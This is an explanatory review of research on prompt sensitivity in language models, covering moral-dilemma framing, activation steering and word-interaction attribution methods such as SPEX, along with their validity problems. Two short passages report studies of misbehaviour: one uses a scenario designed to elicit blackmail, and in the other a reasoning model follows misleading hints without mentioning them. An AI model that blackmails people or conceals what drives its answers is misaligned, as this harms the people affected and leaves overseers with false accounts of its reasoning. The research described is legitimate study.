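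Random variation between runs affects the average shift less than it affects flip rates, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. But the study had no control with irrelevant additions, and the consequentialist and emotional versions were 10 or more words longer than the originals, so part of their effect could come from the added text itself. Length can't explain the relational effect, since that change usually replaces a few words and adds almost none.

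In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed. The relational change raised the share who chose to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, the emotional change by 10.5 and the consequentialist change by 8.3. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the order among people is uncertain. Participants were also told to follow their gut feeling, which may have favored emotion and family ties over calculation.

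Sauter and Schirmer also tested whether people's and models' answers shifted most on the same dilemmas. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on the original dilemmas more often than any other model (65%), but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes 2.5 agreed with people on 35% of the originals, but its correlations were 0.52 for the consequentialist changes and 0.61 for the emotional ones. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 reached that level. These results suggest that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas is a poor predictor of whether it responds to context as they do.

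The researchers could also steer how sensitive one model, Llama 3.1 8B, was to added context. They recorded its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) for a dilemma with and without the context, and subtracted one set from the other. They then averaged these differences over many dilemmas, giving more weight to those where the context had changed the answer, to get a direction associated with that kind of context. Adding this direction to the activations while the model processed new dilemmas made it more sensitive to the context, and subtracting it removed or even reversed the context's effect. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points.

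This shows that developers may be able to adjust a model's sensitivity, but not how sensitive it should be. Sauter and Schirmer describe three options: a model could decline to answer moral dilemmas, stick to rules so that its answers are predictable, or weigh circumstances much as people do. The last option leaves open which people the model should resemble.

### What counts as an error when no answer is agreed?

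A moral dilemma may have no agreed answer, so researchers need some other standard for judging a change in a model's answer. With a math problem, a changed answer means that at least one answer was wrong.

One option is to use human judgment as the baseline. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared models with the general public and with professional philosophers, using scenarios that mixed relevant and irrelevant details. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that a human baseline doesn't suit a world where people hold different values, and proposes structural conditions instead.

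Logical consistency is a less controversial standard. Elkins and Chun point out that a coherent judge who agrees that someone should do something must disagree that they should not. One of their dilemmas concerns a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The American commercial models agreed that he should rob it 40% of the time, but they rejected "He should not rob the store" 98% of the time. These answers are inconsistent unless they mean that robbing the store is permissible but not required. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce this kind of inconsistency. Across all the dilemmas, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first was 57% less sensitive to framing than the version that doesn't.

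Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether models notice the same considerations when irrelevant material surrounds a dilemma. They added unrelated stories, details or chat histories to 1,000 cases and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means the closest possible match, the average similarity between lists with and without the extra material was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

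This result is encouraging, and it is more recent than most of the evidence on stability. But unrelated cases are a weak baseline, and repeated answers to the same unaltered case would be a stricter one. The test also covers only the lists of considerations, so a model could name the same ones each time and still change its verdict.

Stability alone doesn't show that a model judges well. Kilov and colleagues note that a model could pass their test by giving the same generic list for every case. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a related problem in a model trained on moral argument. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing of a situation 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.

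Trivialized dilemmas, such as the altered trolley problem, largely avoid the missing-answer problem. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible has no reason to pull the lever, and neither does someone who thinks causing harm is wrong. Researchers can therefore identify the wrong answer without deciding which moral theory is right.

They also help with what *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. As with the altered puzzles, a model that reproduces the usual answer gets these dilemmas wrong. However, they reveal little about how a model weighs considerations that really conflict. The wheelchair example also shows that researchers should first check the intended answer with people.

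### What would an interaction analysis add?

All these studies test whether a change in wording affects the verdict, but they don't identify which words caused the effect or whether those words acted jointly. A point-of-view rewrite replaces dozens of words at once, so a changed verdict can't be traced to particular words. A surface edit changes very little, but testing one edit at a time can't reveal two edits that change the verdict only when combined.

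The short scenarios from Schröder and colleagues would be a good place to start. "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him" has 13 words, so an experimenter could test every mask without a search algorithm. The "shame" and "shave" versions together would take 12,288 runs, because the two are identical whenever the differing word is masked. With the model's rating as the value function, the results would show whether "shave" raises the rating when fewer of the other words are visible, and which words cancel that effect in the full sentence.

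For longer dilemmas, the features could be considerations rather than words. Sauter and Schirmer note that changing one factor at a time kept them from studying how factors interact, such as when a duty to family conflicts with the greater good. For 108 of their dilemmas, they have the original and the three versions that each change one factor. Adding the four missing combinations would require 25,920 more answers per model and make it possible to measure every interaction among the three factors.

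Whether two changes of wording appear to interact can depend on the value function. Suppose a model breaks the rule 20% of the time in the original dilemma and 40% of the time with either change alone. If the effects add up in log-odds, the model breaks the rule 64% of the time with both changes, and there is no interaction on that scale. In percentage points, simple addition predicts 60%, so the same result shows an interaction of +4 points. An experimenter who wants to know whether family ties and vivid suffering reinforce each other would therefore have to choose the scale before looking at the results.

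## What do word combinations show that the final answer hides?

The studies of moral dilemmas count how often a verdict flips, which misses any change that leaves the answer the same. A model could choose the same option for two wordings of a question while relying on different words each time. Qin, Wang and colleagues looked for such hidden changes in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which covers 50 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

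One of their multiple-choice questions is "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", with the options chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. The researchers put each question into five templates that differ only in capitals and punctuation. In their example, changing "Answers:" to "ANSWERS:" moved a model from the correct answer, B, to A.

### A score for unstable combinations

The features are the nine words of the question and the four options, so there are 8,192 masked versions. The template always stays visible. The value function is the log-odds of the correct letter.

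The researchers extract AND and OR interactions with Li and Zhang's method. They first split each score equally between the two types, then adjust the split to minimize the total strength of all interactions. They rescale the interactions so that the strongest has a strength of 1, and call an interaction salient if its strength exceeds 0.1.

If a salient interaction has the value a under one template and b under the other, its instability is

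2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|).

The sensitivity score averages this change over all interactions that are salient under at least one of the two templates, then over template pairs and questions. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 2.

In the eggs example, the interaction {lay, eggs} moved from 0.6242 to 0.6076, an instability of 0.03. The interaction {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs}, which a person would want the model to use, moved from 0.5175 to −0.0594. Its instability is 2, the maximum, because any change of sign scores 2 no matter how small the second value is. If the value had dropped to +0.0594 instead, the instability would have been 1.59. If these are rescaled values, −0.0594 is too small to count as salient, so the combination disappeared rather than reversed.

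When the answer changed between templates, about half of the salient interactions changed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable (60% to 80% in the individual examples).

The models' sensitivity scores ranged from 1.268 to 1.752. Qin and colleagues identify four factors that lower the score, and the table shows an example of three of them.

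| Factor | Without it, or less of it | With it, or more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on instructions | Llama 3 8B, base: 1.655 | Llama 3 8B, instruct: 1.473 |
| Size | Qwen2.5 0.5B: 1.684 | Qwen2.5 72B: 1.268 |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3 30B-A3B: 1.580 | Qwen3 4B: 1.484 |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of them, about 3 billion of 30 billion in the Qwen3 example. The trends have exceptions. Fine-tuning slightly raised OLMoE's score, and OLMo 2 barely improved between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

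The fourth factor is adding worked examples to the prompt, and the first example usually helped most. But these prompts also began with an instruction to choose the single best answer, which the basic templates lack, so the instruction may account for some of the improvement.

The researchers also divided the interactions into thirds by order. With 13 features, "low" means up to four words, "mid" five to eight, and "high" nine or more. {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} is therefore a low-order interaction on this scale, as the four-word group in the altered trolley problem would be. Low-order interactions were the most stable and high-order ones the least. All four factors mainly made the low-order interactions more stable and had little effect on the high-order ones. The same patterns appeared on open-ended tasks with paraphrased instructions, mostly in tests of the Llama 2 family.

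### Exact matching holds for any list of numbers

A theorem called universal matching states that the interactions add up to the model's exact score on every masked version of the input. Qin and colleagues infer from it that interactions are the patterns "that constitute the LLM's internal logic". That doesn't follow, because the proof assumes nothing about language models, and the same formulas fit any list of scores, even random ones.

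The near-zero matching errors that *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports on real models show only that the arithmetic was done correctly, since any other result would have required a software bug. The paper presents these errors as empirical support for explanations based on word combinations, but they don't test the model.

An exact description isn't unique either. Here are three descriptions of the invented scores for "never fails" (0 with neither word, −1 with "never", −2 with "fails", +3 with both):

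| Interaction | AND terms only | AND and OR terms | Another split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| "fails" | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| both words present (AND) | +6 | +5 | +4 |
| at least one present (OR) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Total strength | 9 | 7 | 7 |

All three splits reproduce every score. The last two also tie for the smallest possible total, so the rule for choosing a split allows either one. Yet "never" has a negative effect, no effect or a positive effect, depending on the column. Matching the scores exactly therefore isn't enough to reveal the model's internal logic, because incompatible splits can all do it.

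Interactions describe how the output depends on which words are visible, and many different internal mechanisms could produce the same dependence. For example, a lookup table that stored the same four scores would have the same interactions.

Sparsity is a finding because the scores might not have been sparse. Random scores would need thousands of terms, whereas Qin and colleagues needed only 3% of interactions, which is about 490 terms for a question with 13 features. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports that a prompt usually needs 50 to 150. The extraction looks for a short list, so a useful control would be to shuffle the scores among the masks and run it again. If the shuffled scores needed far more terms, the sparsity would have to come from the model rather than the extraction. It would still show only that the model's outputs follow a fairly simple pattern.

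### Noise could produce much of the instability

The two tied descriptions of "never fails" also show a problem with the sensitivity score. After rescaling, the formula gives them a score of 1.21, even though the model's scores are identical. The most stable of the 50 models scored 1.268. An exact tie is an extreme case, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the starting values of the optimization also made a large difference.

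Chance alone also produces many sign changes. If the interactions under two templates were unrelated, about half would differ in sign, which is the rate the researchers found when the answer changed. For unrelated values from a normal distribution, the average instability would be about 1.44, and 43 of the 50 models scored higher. This doesn't mean that their interactions are random, because the right baseline depends on the data. For unrelated sparse lists, the average would be closer to 2, since an interaction that is strong in one list would usually be near zero in the other. The paper doesn't include a baseline.

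Noise is a bigger problem at high orders, because the error of an AND interaction grows with the number of scores it combines. Suppose an interaction's true value is +0.5 under both templates, and every masked score has an independent random error. The table shows how often the measured interaction would have opposite signs under the two templates.

| Words in the group | Error of 0.1 per score | Error of 0.05 per score |
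|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 1% |
| 8 | 47% | 39% |
| 12 | 50% | 49% |

The largest groups of words change sign about half the time. Halving the error makes the sign much more stable for groups of four, slightly more for groups of eight and hardly at all for groups of twelve. The four factors affected groups of different sizes in the same pattern. Qin and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that models have difficulty stabilizing complex combinations. But a larger or fine-tuned model could produce this pattern simply because its scores on masked prompts are less erratic.

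Earlier research supports part of this explanation. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) added noise to the inputs of neural networks and found that the variance of interactions grew roughly exponentially with order. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that noise is not the cause, because the ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order. However, that ratio compares the noise in the input with the size of the input, so it leaves out the error, derived in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, that builds up when the formula adds and subtracts many outputs.

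The sensitivity paper doesn't control for this. Its models always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness of sampling but not the irregular effects of particular masks. The researchers report no repeated extractions and no comparison with shuffled interactions of the same order. They also leave out the error term that Chen and colleagues added to the method to absorb noise. The ranking of models barely changed across the 16 salience thresholds they tried, but each threshold was the same for all orders, so none corrects for noise that grows with order.

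The score probably measures something real. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers across templates, and in the Qwen2.5 family the score fell with every increase in size. The claim about instability hidden behind an unchanged answer is weaker, but the existing data could test it. Among questions that a model answers the same way under two templates, answers to those with unstable interactions should change more often under the other three. If they don't, the hidden instability has little practical meaning.

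### Right verdicts from the wrong facts

A more direct use of interactions is to check whether a correct answer depends on the facts that justify it. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) tests this for legal verdicts. Its 2025 revision covers two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese.

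In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Charlie is slightly injured. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM correctly named Andy's crime as assault. A panel of 16 legal experts and volunteers sorted ten phrases from the case into three groups:

- Relevant: "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured".
- Irrelevant: "morning", "had an argument".
- Forbidden, because they describe what Bob did: "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring", "death".

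An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divide each OR interaction equally among its phrases and count the relevant phrases' share as reliable. The reliability ratio is the total strength of the reliable effects divided by the total strength of all salient effects.

SaulLM's ratio for this case was 41.5%, and BAI-Law's was 44.5%. Some of SaulLM's strongest effects came from the right phrases, such as "slightly injured" (+0.47) and "bit" (+0.33). But "death" lowered the score for assault by 1.04, and "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93, although both phrases concern Bob. The study tested 100 cases from each of five legal datasets and concluded that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict.

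The ratio depends heavily on how many phrases have each label, so it may be less alarming than it sounds. The next table shows the percentage of all possible AND groups that would count as reliable in this case and in a second case, a fistfight with four relevant phrases, six irrelevant ones and no forbidden ones.

| Phrases in the group | Axe and shovel case | Fistfight case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
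| 2 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 7% | 93% |

In the fistfight case, the two legal models had ratios of 76.9% and 77.0%. They may have handled this case better, but groups chosen at random would also score higher on it. A ratio of 41.5% is hard to judge without knowing what random groups would score.

The ratio also does not account for effects that cancel each other out. The effects of "death", "with a shovel" and "injuring" (+0.19) have a combined strength of 2.16 but add up to only +0.08, so together they barely changed the score for the full text. The researchers measured cancellation separately and found that it removed 63% to 98% of interaction strength in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. They interpret this as a sign of ambiguity in the models' judgments, but noise would also produce cancellation, as would a model that first reacts to a word like "death" and then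 corrects for the context.

The study's most convincing evidence comes from a test that used complete, readable prompts and didn't need the ratio. In this third case, two men with a knife rob Andy, a judge. SaulLM named the crime as robbery, and it gave the same answer when the researchers made Andy a lawyer or a policeman. When they made him a volunteer or a programmer, the answer became "Not mentioned", although the victim's job should make no difference.

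Interactions helped the researchers trace the change, but the reliability rule did not flag the bias. The interaction between the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation was changed from judge to volunteer. The rule counts this interaction as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and the victim's job is classed as irrelevant rather than forbidden. As a result, an interaction that helped to carry the bias improved the model's reliability ratio.

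The researchers also argue that their findings challenge the belief that language models can follow long chains of reasoning, because most of the interaction strength was in small groups of phrases. But the prompt asked for the charge in one word, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. The result can't show what the DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, would do if it could reason first.

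### Separating memory from context

The familiar answer to an altered puzzle seems to come from memory, while the changed fact is in the prompt. In *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to separate the influence of memory from that of the prompt within each interaction. One of their prompts begins with the premise that Caren is a teacher. The rest, called the question, introduces Emily as Caren's colleague and ends with "Emily works as a", which the model should complete with "teacher".

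The researchers measure interactions among words in the question under three conditions: with the question alone, with the full prompt, and averaged over ten equivalent prompts. The ten include the original and nine variants that change names, paraphrase the premise or add irrelevant details. Suppose an interaction is 0.2 with the question alone, 0.9 in the full prompt and 0.8 on average. The method divides the 0.9 into three parts:

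- Foundational memorization: 0.2, the effect without the premise.
- In-context reasoning: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the average effect of adding the premise.
- Chaotic memorization: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, the effect of this particular wording.

The researchers applied this to ten original prompts and three models, all now old. The first row of the table is what remains after subtracting the two shares they report.

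| Share of total effect strength | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational memorization | 53.5% | 49.6% | 46.9% |
| In-context reasoning | 39.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Chaotic memorization | 7.4% | 7.6% | 7.8% |

The two studies used different models and tasks and measured change differently, which may explain why one found a small chaotic share while the other found that a change of capitals makes most salient interactions unstable. Lou and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes, so strong interactions count most. The sensitivity score uses each interaction's relative change, so one that moves from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one that moves from 1 to −1. A model's most important combinations could therefore stay fairly steady even when its sensitivity score is high.

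The method uses the labels "reasoning" and "memorization" more broadly than usual. "Reasoning" means any change that the premise causes, so a model that merely copied the nearest profession would get the same credit as one that worked out what colleagues have in common. "Memorization" covers everything the model does without the premise, including grammar and guessing.

Lou and colleagues also found that adding the premise mainly removed high-order interactions. They suggest that the model uses the premise to filter out irrelevant memories. Noise could produce the same result, because averaging over ten prompts cancels much of the random error, while the results for the question alone are not averaged. A high-order interaction that was only noise in the question would shrink in the average, and the method would count it as memory that the premise had eliminated.

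In another prompt, Peter is a pianist, Emily is his apprentice, and the model has to complete "Emily plays the". The researchers attributed 76% of the interaction between "Emily" and "plays" to foundational memorization, which suggested that the model would answer "piano" largely from memorized word patterns. When they replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, the model answered "violin".

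This shows that a memorized association can override the context, as in altered puzzles. But it doesn't confirm that "Emily plays" had triggered "piano", because the new name brought its own strong association. A better test would keep Emily and make Peter a violinist. If the model still answered "piano", that would confirm that "Emily plays" triggers it.

Later studies applied the same method to other questions. In 2026, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* examined which interactions different models share, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* examined what fine-tuning changes. Neither separates memory from context, so that distinction remains untested on models that reason before they answer.

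## When can an explanation by word combinations be wrong?

A list of word combinations can describe the masked prompts accurately and still be wrong about the full prompt. SPEX and ProxySPEX keep each word about half the time, so a masked version of the 47-word trolley story keeps 23.5 words on average. The chance that a random mask keeps at least 40 words is about 1 in 1.9 million. In a ProxySPEX search with 2,090 masks, the most complete version would typically have about 35 words and would still be missing about 12.

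### Scores from broken text

The Banzhaf interaction index of a four-word group averages the group's effect over every selection of the other words. The trolley story has 8.8 trillion such selections, and the complete prompt is one of them.

Suppose the four words in the trolley story had an interaction of −8 whenever "away" was masked and 0 whenever it was visible. Their index would be −4, although they don't interact in the complete prompt. The list would contain a clue to this, because the same four words plus "away" would form a five-word group with an index of +8. But SPEX can't report groups of more than five words. If the interaction disappeared only when two other words were both visible, the list could include the two five-word groups that contain the four words and one of the others, but not the six-word group, so it would describe the effect only in part.

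It is better to search with half the words masked and then test the resulting groups in fuller text than to keep 90% of the words during the search. At 90%, all four words of a group would be missing together in only one mask in 10,000. To test a group, the experimenter can run the model on all 16 combinations of its words kept or masked, first with half of the other words visible, then with 90%, and finally with all of them. If the interaction shrinks as more words become visible, it describes how the model handles fragments rather than the full text.

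Marginal methods weight the masks differently. A Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other words present, from 0 to 46, so contexts with at least 40 of them get 15% of the weight. In a Banzhaf value, those contexts get about 1 part in 6.4 million. SHAP therefore reflects nearly complete prompts much better, but it gives another 15% to contexts with at most six other words, and a high score may come from those. LIME favors versions close to the original, to a degree the user sets.

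The choice of placeholder can also affect the explanation. DistilBERT has a special token for an unknown word, but GPT-4o mini doesn't, so it receives the placeholder as ordinary characters and may treat a story full of them as corrupted text or a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. Other researchers delete the chosen text or overwrite it with the token that normally ends a text. But deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and an end-of-text token may lead the model to treat what follows as a new document.

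Sarpong and Commey point out that replacing removed features with fixed or randomly drawn values gives the same results as replacing them with plausible ones only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. No published comparison seems to show how much the choice of replacement changes the list of interactions found in a chat model.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence in *Thought Branches*. They inserted sentences into models' written reasoning in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other models had little effect on the decision. Sentences with the same kind of message that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. So text that a model wouldn't produce can give a misleading picture of what influences it. This result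 may not carry over to placeholders, because a prompt is always someone else's text. The practical remedy is to repeat the analysis with a second placeholder and to test the important groups with natural words.

### A score that misses the decision

The value function for the trolley problem ignores every answer except "True" and "False". If a badly damaged prompt makes the model almost certain to refuse, leaving 0.9% for "True" and 0.1% for "False", the score is the same as if the probabilities were 90% and 10%. Recording the combined probability of the two answers would reveal such cases. When that probability is low, the score is a poor guide to what the model would do.

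The words that determine an answer may also differ from those that make the model confident in it. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate methods for explaining one word's score, the whole probability distribution and the model's uncertainty. The last two identified influential tokens better than established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These methods need access to the model's internals, but researchers who use masking must also choose which of the three to explain.

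### Models that reason before they answer

A one-word score is much less useful for a model that first writes out its reasoning. The probability of an answer is then

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning), summed over every line of reasoning the model might write.

Changing a word in the prompt can affect both factors. The numbers below are invented for a model that either detects that the trolley is heading away or doesn't.

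| | Original story | "Trolley" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that notices "away" | 30% | 90% |
| "True" after noticing | 98% | 98% |
| "True" after missing it | 3% | 3% |
| "True" overall | 31.5% | 88.5% |

If the experimenter saved one response that missed "away" and recalculated only its final answer, the probability of "True" would be 3% with either wording. The word would seem to have no effect, even though replacing it corrects most answers.

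One improvement is to score the saved reasoning along with the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and a masked one, and measures the change in the log-probability of the entire saved response. It then works backward through the network to give each input token a positive or negative share of that change. When the tokens in Qwen3-8B's prompts were masked starting with the highest-ranked, the response's probability fell faster with *DeltaTrace*'s ranking than with those of six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks.

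In the example, this score would reflect the replacement of "trolley", because the saved reasoning becomes seven times less likely. But it wouldn't show whether the answer changes, since the model might reach the same answer through different reasoning. The method also hides interactions, because when two quantities inside the network change together, it splits their joint effect equally between them and produces one score per token.

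Other methods trace influence through the intermediate text. Suppose an answer depends 20% on one prompt word, "lever", and 80% on an earlier reasoning step, which in turn depends 90% on "away" and 10% on "lever". Attribution that considers only direct links from prompt to answer gives "away" no credit. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, multiply the shares along each path and add the results, which gives "away" 72% and "lever" 28%. In tests on several small models and datasets, this method produced more faithful attributions, with average gains of up to 40%. To keep the calculation stable, they set negative influences to zero, so the explanation leaves out any word that only made the answer less likely.

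*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, and *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to long conversations with AI agents. In those conversations, direct attribution often stopped before reaching the true source. When the source was two steps back, direct attribution gave a score to fewer than 20% of the relevant turns, while tracing each step in turn gave a score to more than 50%.

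Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish analysis of a single saved response from analysis of the range of responses a model might give in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their method analyzes a single saved response. It deletes each sentence or step once and measures how the probability of later steps changes, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. It then fits an additive formula, which can't represent steps that matter only in combination, although they note that other formulas are possible.

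Macar and colleagues argue that a single response isn't enough to explain a model's answer. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and collected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each response into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The model usually gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences. The hint had gradually shaped the reasoning, and its influence remained after they removed it. Masking the hint while keeping the saved reasoning would therefore miss part of its effect.

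It is therefore more reliable to have the model reason afresh many times and measure the share of each final answer, as suggested for the trolley problem. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses 100 continuations to measure the importance of a single reasoning sentence, but a four-word interaction needs more. With 100 responses for each of the 16 versions of the prompt, the standard error of each share can be as high as 5 percentage points, and combining the 16 shares raises it to as much as 20 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 1,600 responses per version, or 25,600 in all. A simpler comparison, such as the original prompt against one with all four words replaced, needs far fewer.

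### Interactions that the search doesn't find

SPEX and ProxySPEX both rely on sparsity. If 10,000 groups had equally large coefficients, the 200 that ProxySPEX usually keeps would explain only 2% of the variation in the scores. A low R² on masks not used in the fit is a warning sign. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that when the trees predict the model's scores poorly, the interactions they contain may not represent the model's reasoning. An average R² across many prompts doesn't show how well the explanation fits a particular prompt. On longer question-answering inputs, SPEX left a third to a half of the variation unexplained.

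A surrogate can also have a high R² but mispredict the model's score for the complete prompt, because that one prompt has almost no influence on R². The surrogate's prediction for the complete prompt should therefore be compared with the model's actual score. If the surrogate for the trolley story predicted "True" when the model answered "False", it couldn't explain that answer, however well it predicted the model's scores for the fragments.

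When the fit is poor, more masks may help. For a prompt of moderate length, an experimenter can also skip the search and fit a coefficient for every small group of words. A 47-word story has 17,343 groups of up to three words, which is manageable for a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Kang and colleagues suggest that a better version of SPEX would choose between this regression and the full search depending on the prompt. If neither method predicts well, using sentences as features may give a more reliable but less detailed result.

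### Results that change, and results that agree but are wrong

Two searches on the same prompt use different random masks and may return different groups. The bootstrap can test how stable a group is without new calls to the language model. The experimenter draws 2,090 masks at random from the 2,090 already recorded, allowing repeats, fits the trees again, and does this 100 times. A group that appears among the strongest 20 in 95 of the fits is much more credible than one that appears in 30. But because the bootstrap reuses the same scores, only a new search can reveal a problem that affected all of them, such as a bad placeholder or a temporary change in a commercial model.

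Different attribution methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected because the methods define importance differently, as interaction indices do.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP and two gradient-based methods on 116 features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The three methods ranked the features' importance to a small neural network that used them to classify sentiment, and these rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed each feature directly and measured how much GPT-2 came to favor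 "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The attribution scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the sizes of these effects and didn't reliably predict their direction.

The comparison is somewhat harsh because the attributions explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. An attribution could be right about the classifier and wrong about GPT-2. Still, methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake. SPEX and ProxySPEX use the same placeholder and similar masks, so if both found the same group, that would be only weak evidence that the group matters in natural text.

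### Inputs, mechanisms and training

Even a stable, well-tested combination only shows which inputs matter. Butler and colleagues describe finding those inputs as a first step toward studying how a model computes its answer from them. They also treated attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, as the features. They switched off different sets of heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and recorded its accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove than when they used an additive method or took the best of 5,000 random sets. This shows which parts of the network matter together, but not what they compute. Outsiders can't run the experiment on GPT-4o mini because they can't switch off its attention heads.

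An interaction among words does not show how the model learned it. The interaction among "trolley", "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" could come from many copies of the classic problem in the training text, from later training that rewarded answers about saving lives, or from a general association between levers and taking action. All three could produce identical scores on every mask, so overfitting remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require something like comparing two similar models, only one of which had seen the classic story. Kang and colleagues warn users of SPEX not to over-interpret its results.

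### How SPEX scores on a five-tier scale

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading interpretation methods in five tiers, each requiring stronger outside evidence than the one before. Sanchez and Yu judged SPEX mainly on HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

| Tier | What it requires | Grade for SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | An accurate AI system, and an interpretation that is faithful to it and useful for the task | Partial |
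| 2. Epistemic grounding | Review by independent experts or against trusted knowledge | Partial |
| 3. Semantic understanding | Stable results that different readers understand in the same way | Unaddressed |
| 4. Transferability | Success on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers | Partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | Actions based on the results, with confirmed benefits | Unaddressed |

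SPEX falls short on the first two tiers because of what Sanchez and Yu call a semantic gap. It outputs logical combinations that researchers find hard to interpret and that don't correspond to existing knowledge. The human labels for HotpotQA mark what is relevant but not how the pieces combine.

Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX, which makes their low grades more credible. But Yu also helped develop the other three methods in the comparison. One of these, the iterative random forest, finds combinations that recur across many decision trees. It got the best grades, which is less surprising given that its development inspired the five tiers. Sanchez and Yu describe their assessments of the other methods as brief demonstrations, and they don't discuss the trolley replacement test, which is probably the closest SPEX has come to the fifth tier.

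Tests of the iterative random forest offer a useful example of how to check such explanations. In a study of heart disease, specialists reviewed genes and gene combinations without knowing which were the method's top results and which were middle-ranked or random controls. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the method's five findings. There seems to be no comparable test for combinations of words.

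### A short checking procedure

Someone who finds a striking combination in a prompt can test it in five steps, starting with those that need the least new data:

1. **Test the surrogate on unseen masks.** Hold back about 1,000 masks, calculate R² for this prompt alone, and compare the predicted and actual scores for the complete prompt. If either result is poor, improve the fit before interpreting any group.
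2. **Repeat the search.** Use new masks each time, and a different placeholder at least once. Keep only the groups that return with the same sign and a similar size.
3. **Replace the words in the complete prompt.** Use natural words that preserve the facts, first one at a time and then together, with several replacements for each word. For a model that reasons first, count the answers from fresh responses.
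4. **Do the same with matched random groups.** Choose, for example, 20 other groups with the same number of words and similar parts of speech. If the original group were no different from these, it would have the largest effect only once in 21 times.
5. **Try other prompts with the same structure.** Write new altered dilemmas that played no part in the search, along with versions in which the familiar answer is correct. Replacing the suspected words should reduce errors in the altered versions without causing new ones in the others.

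A group that fails the third step may still describe how the model responds to fragments. A group that passes the first four steps but fails the fifth explains only a single prompt, which may be enough for someone debugging it.
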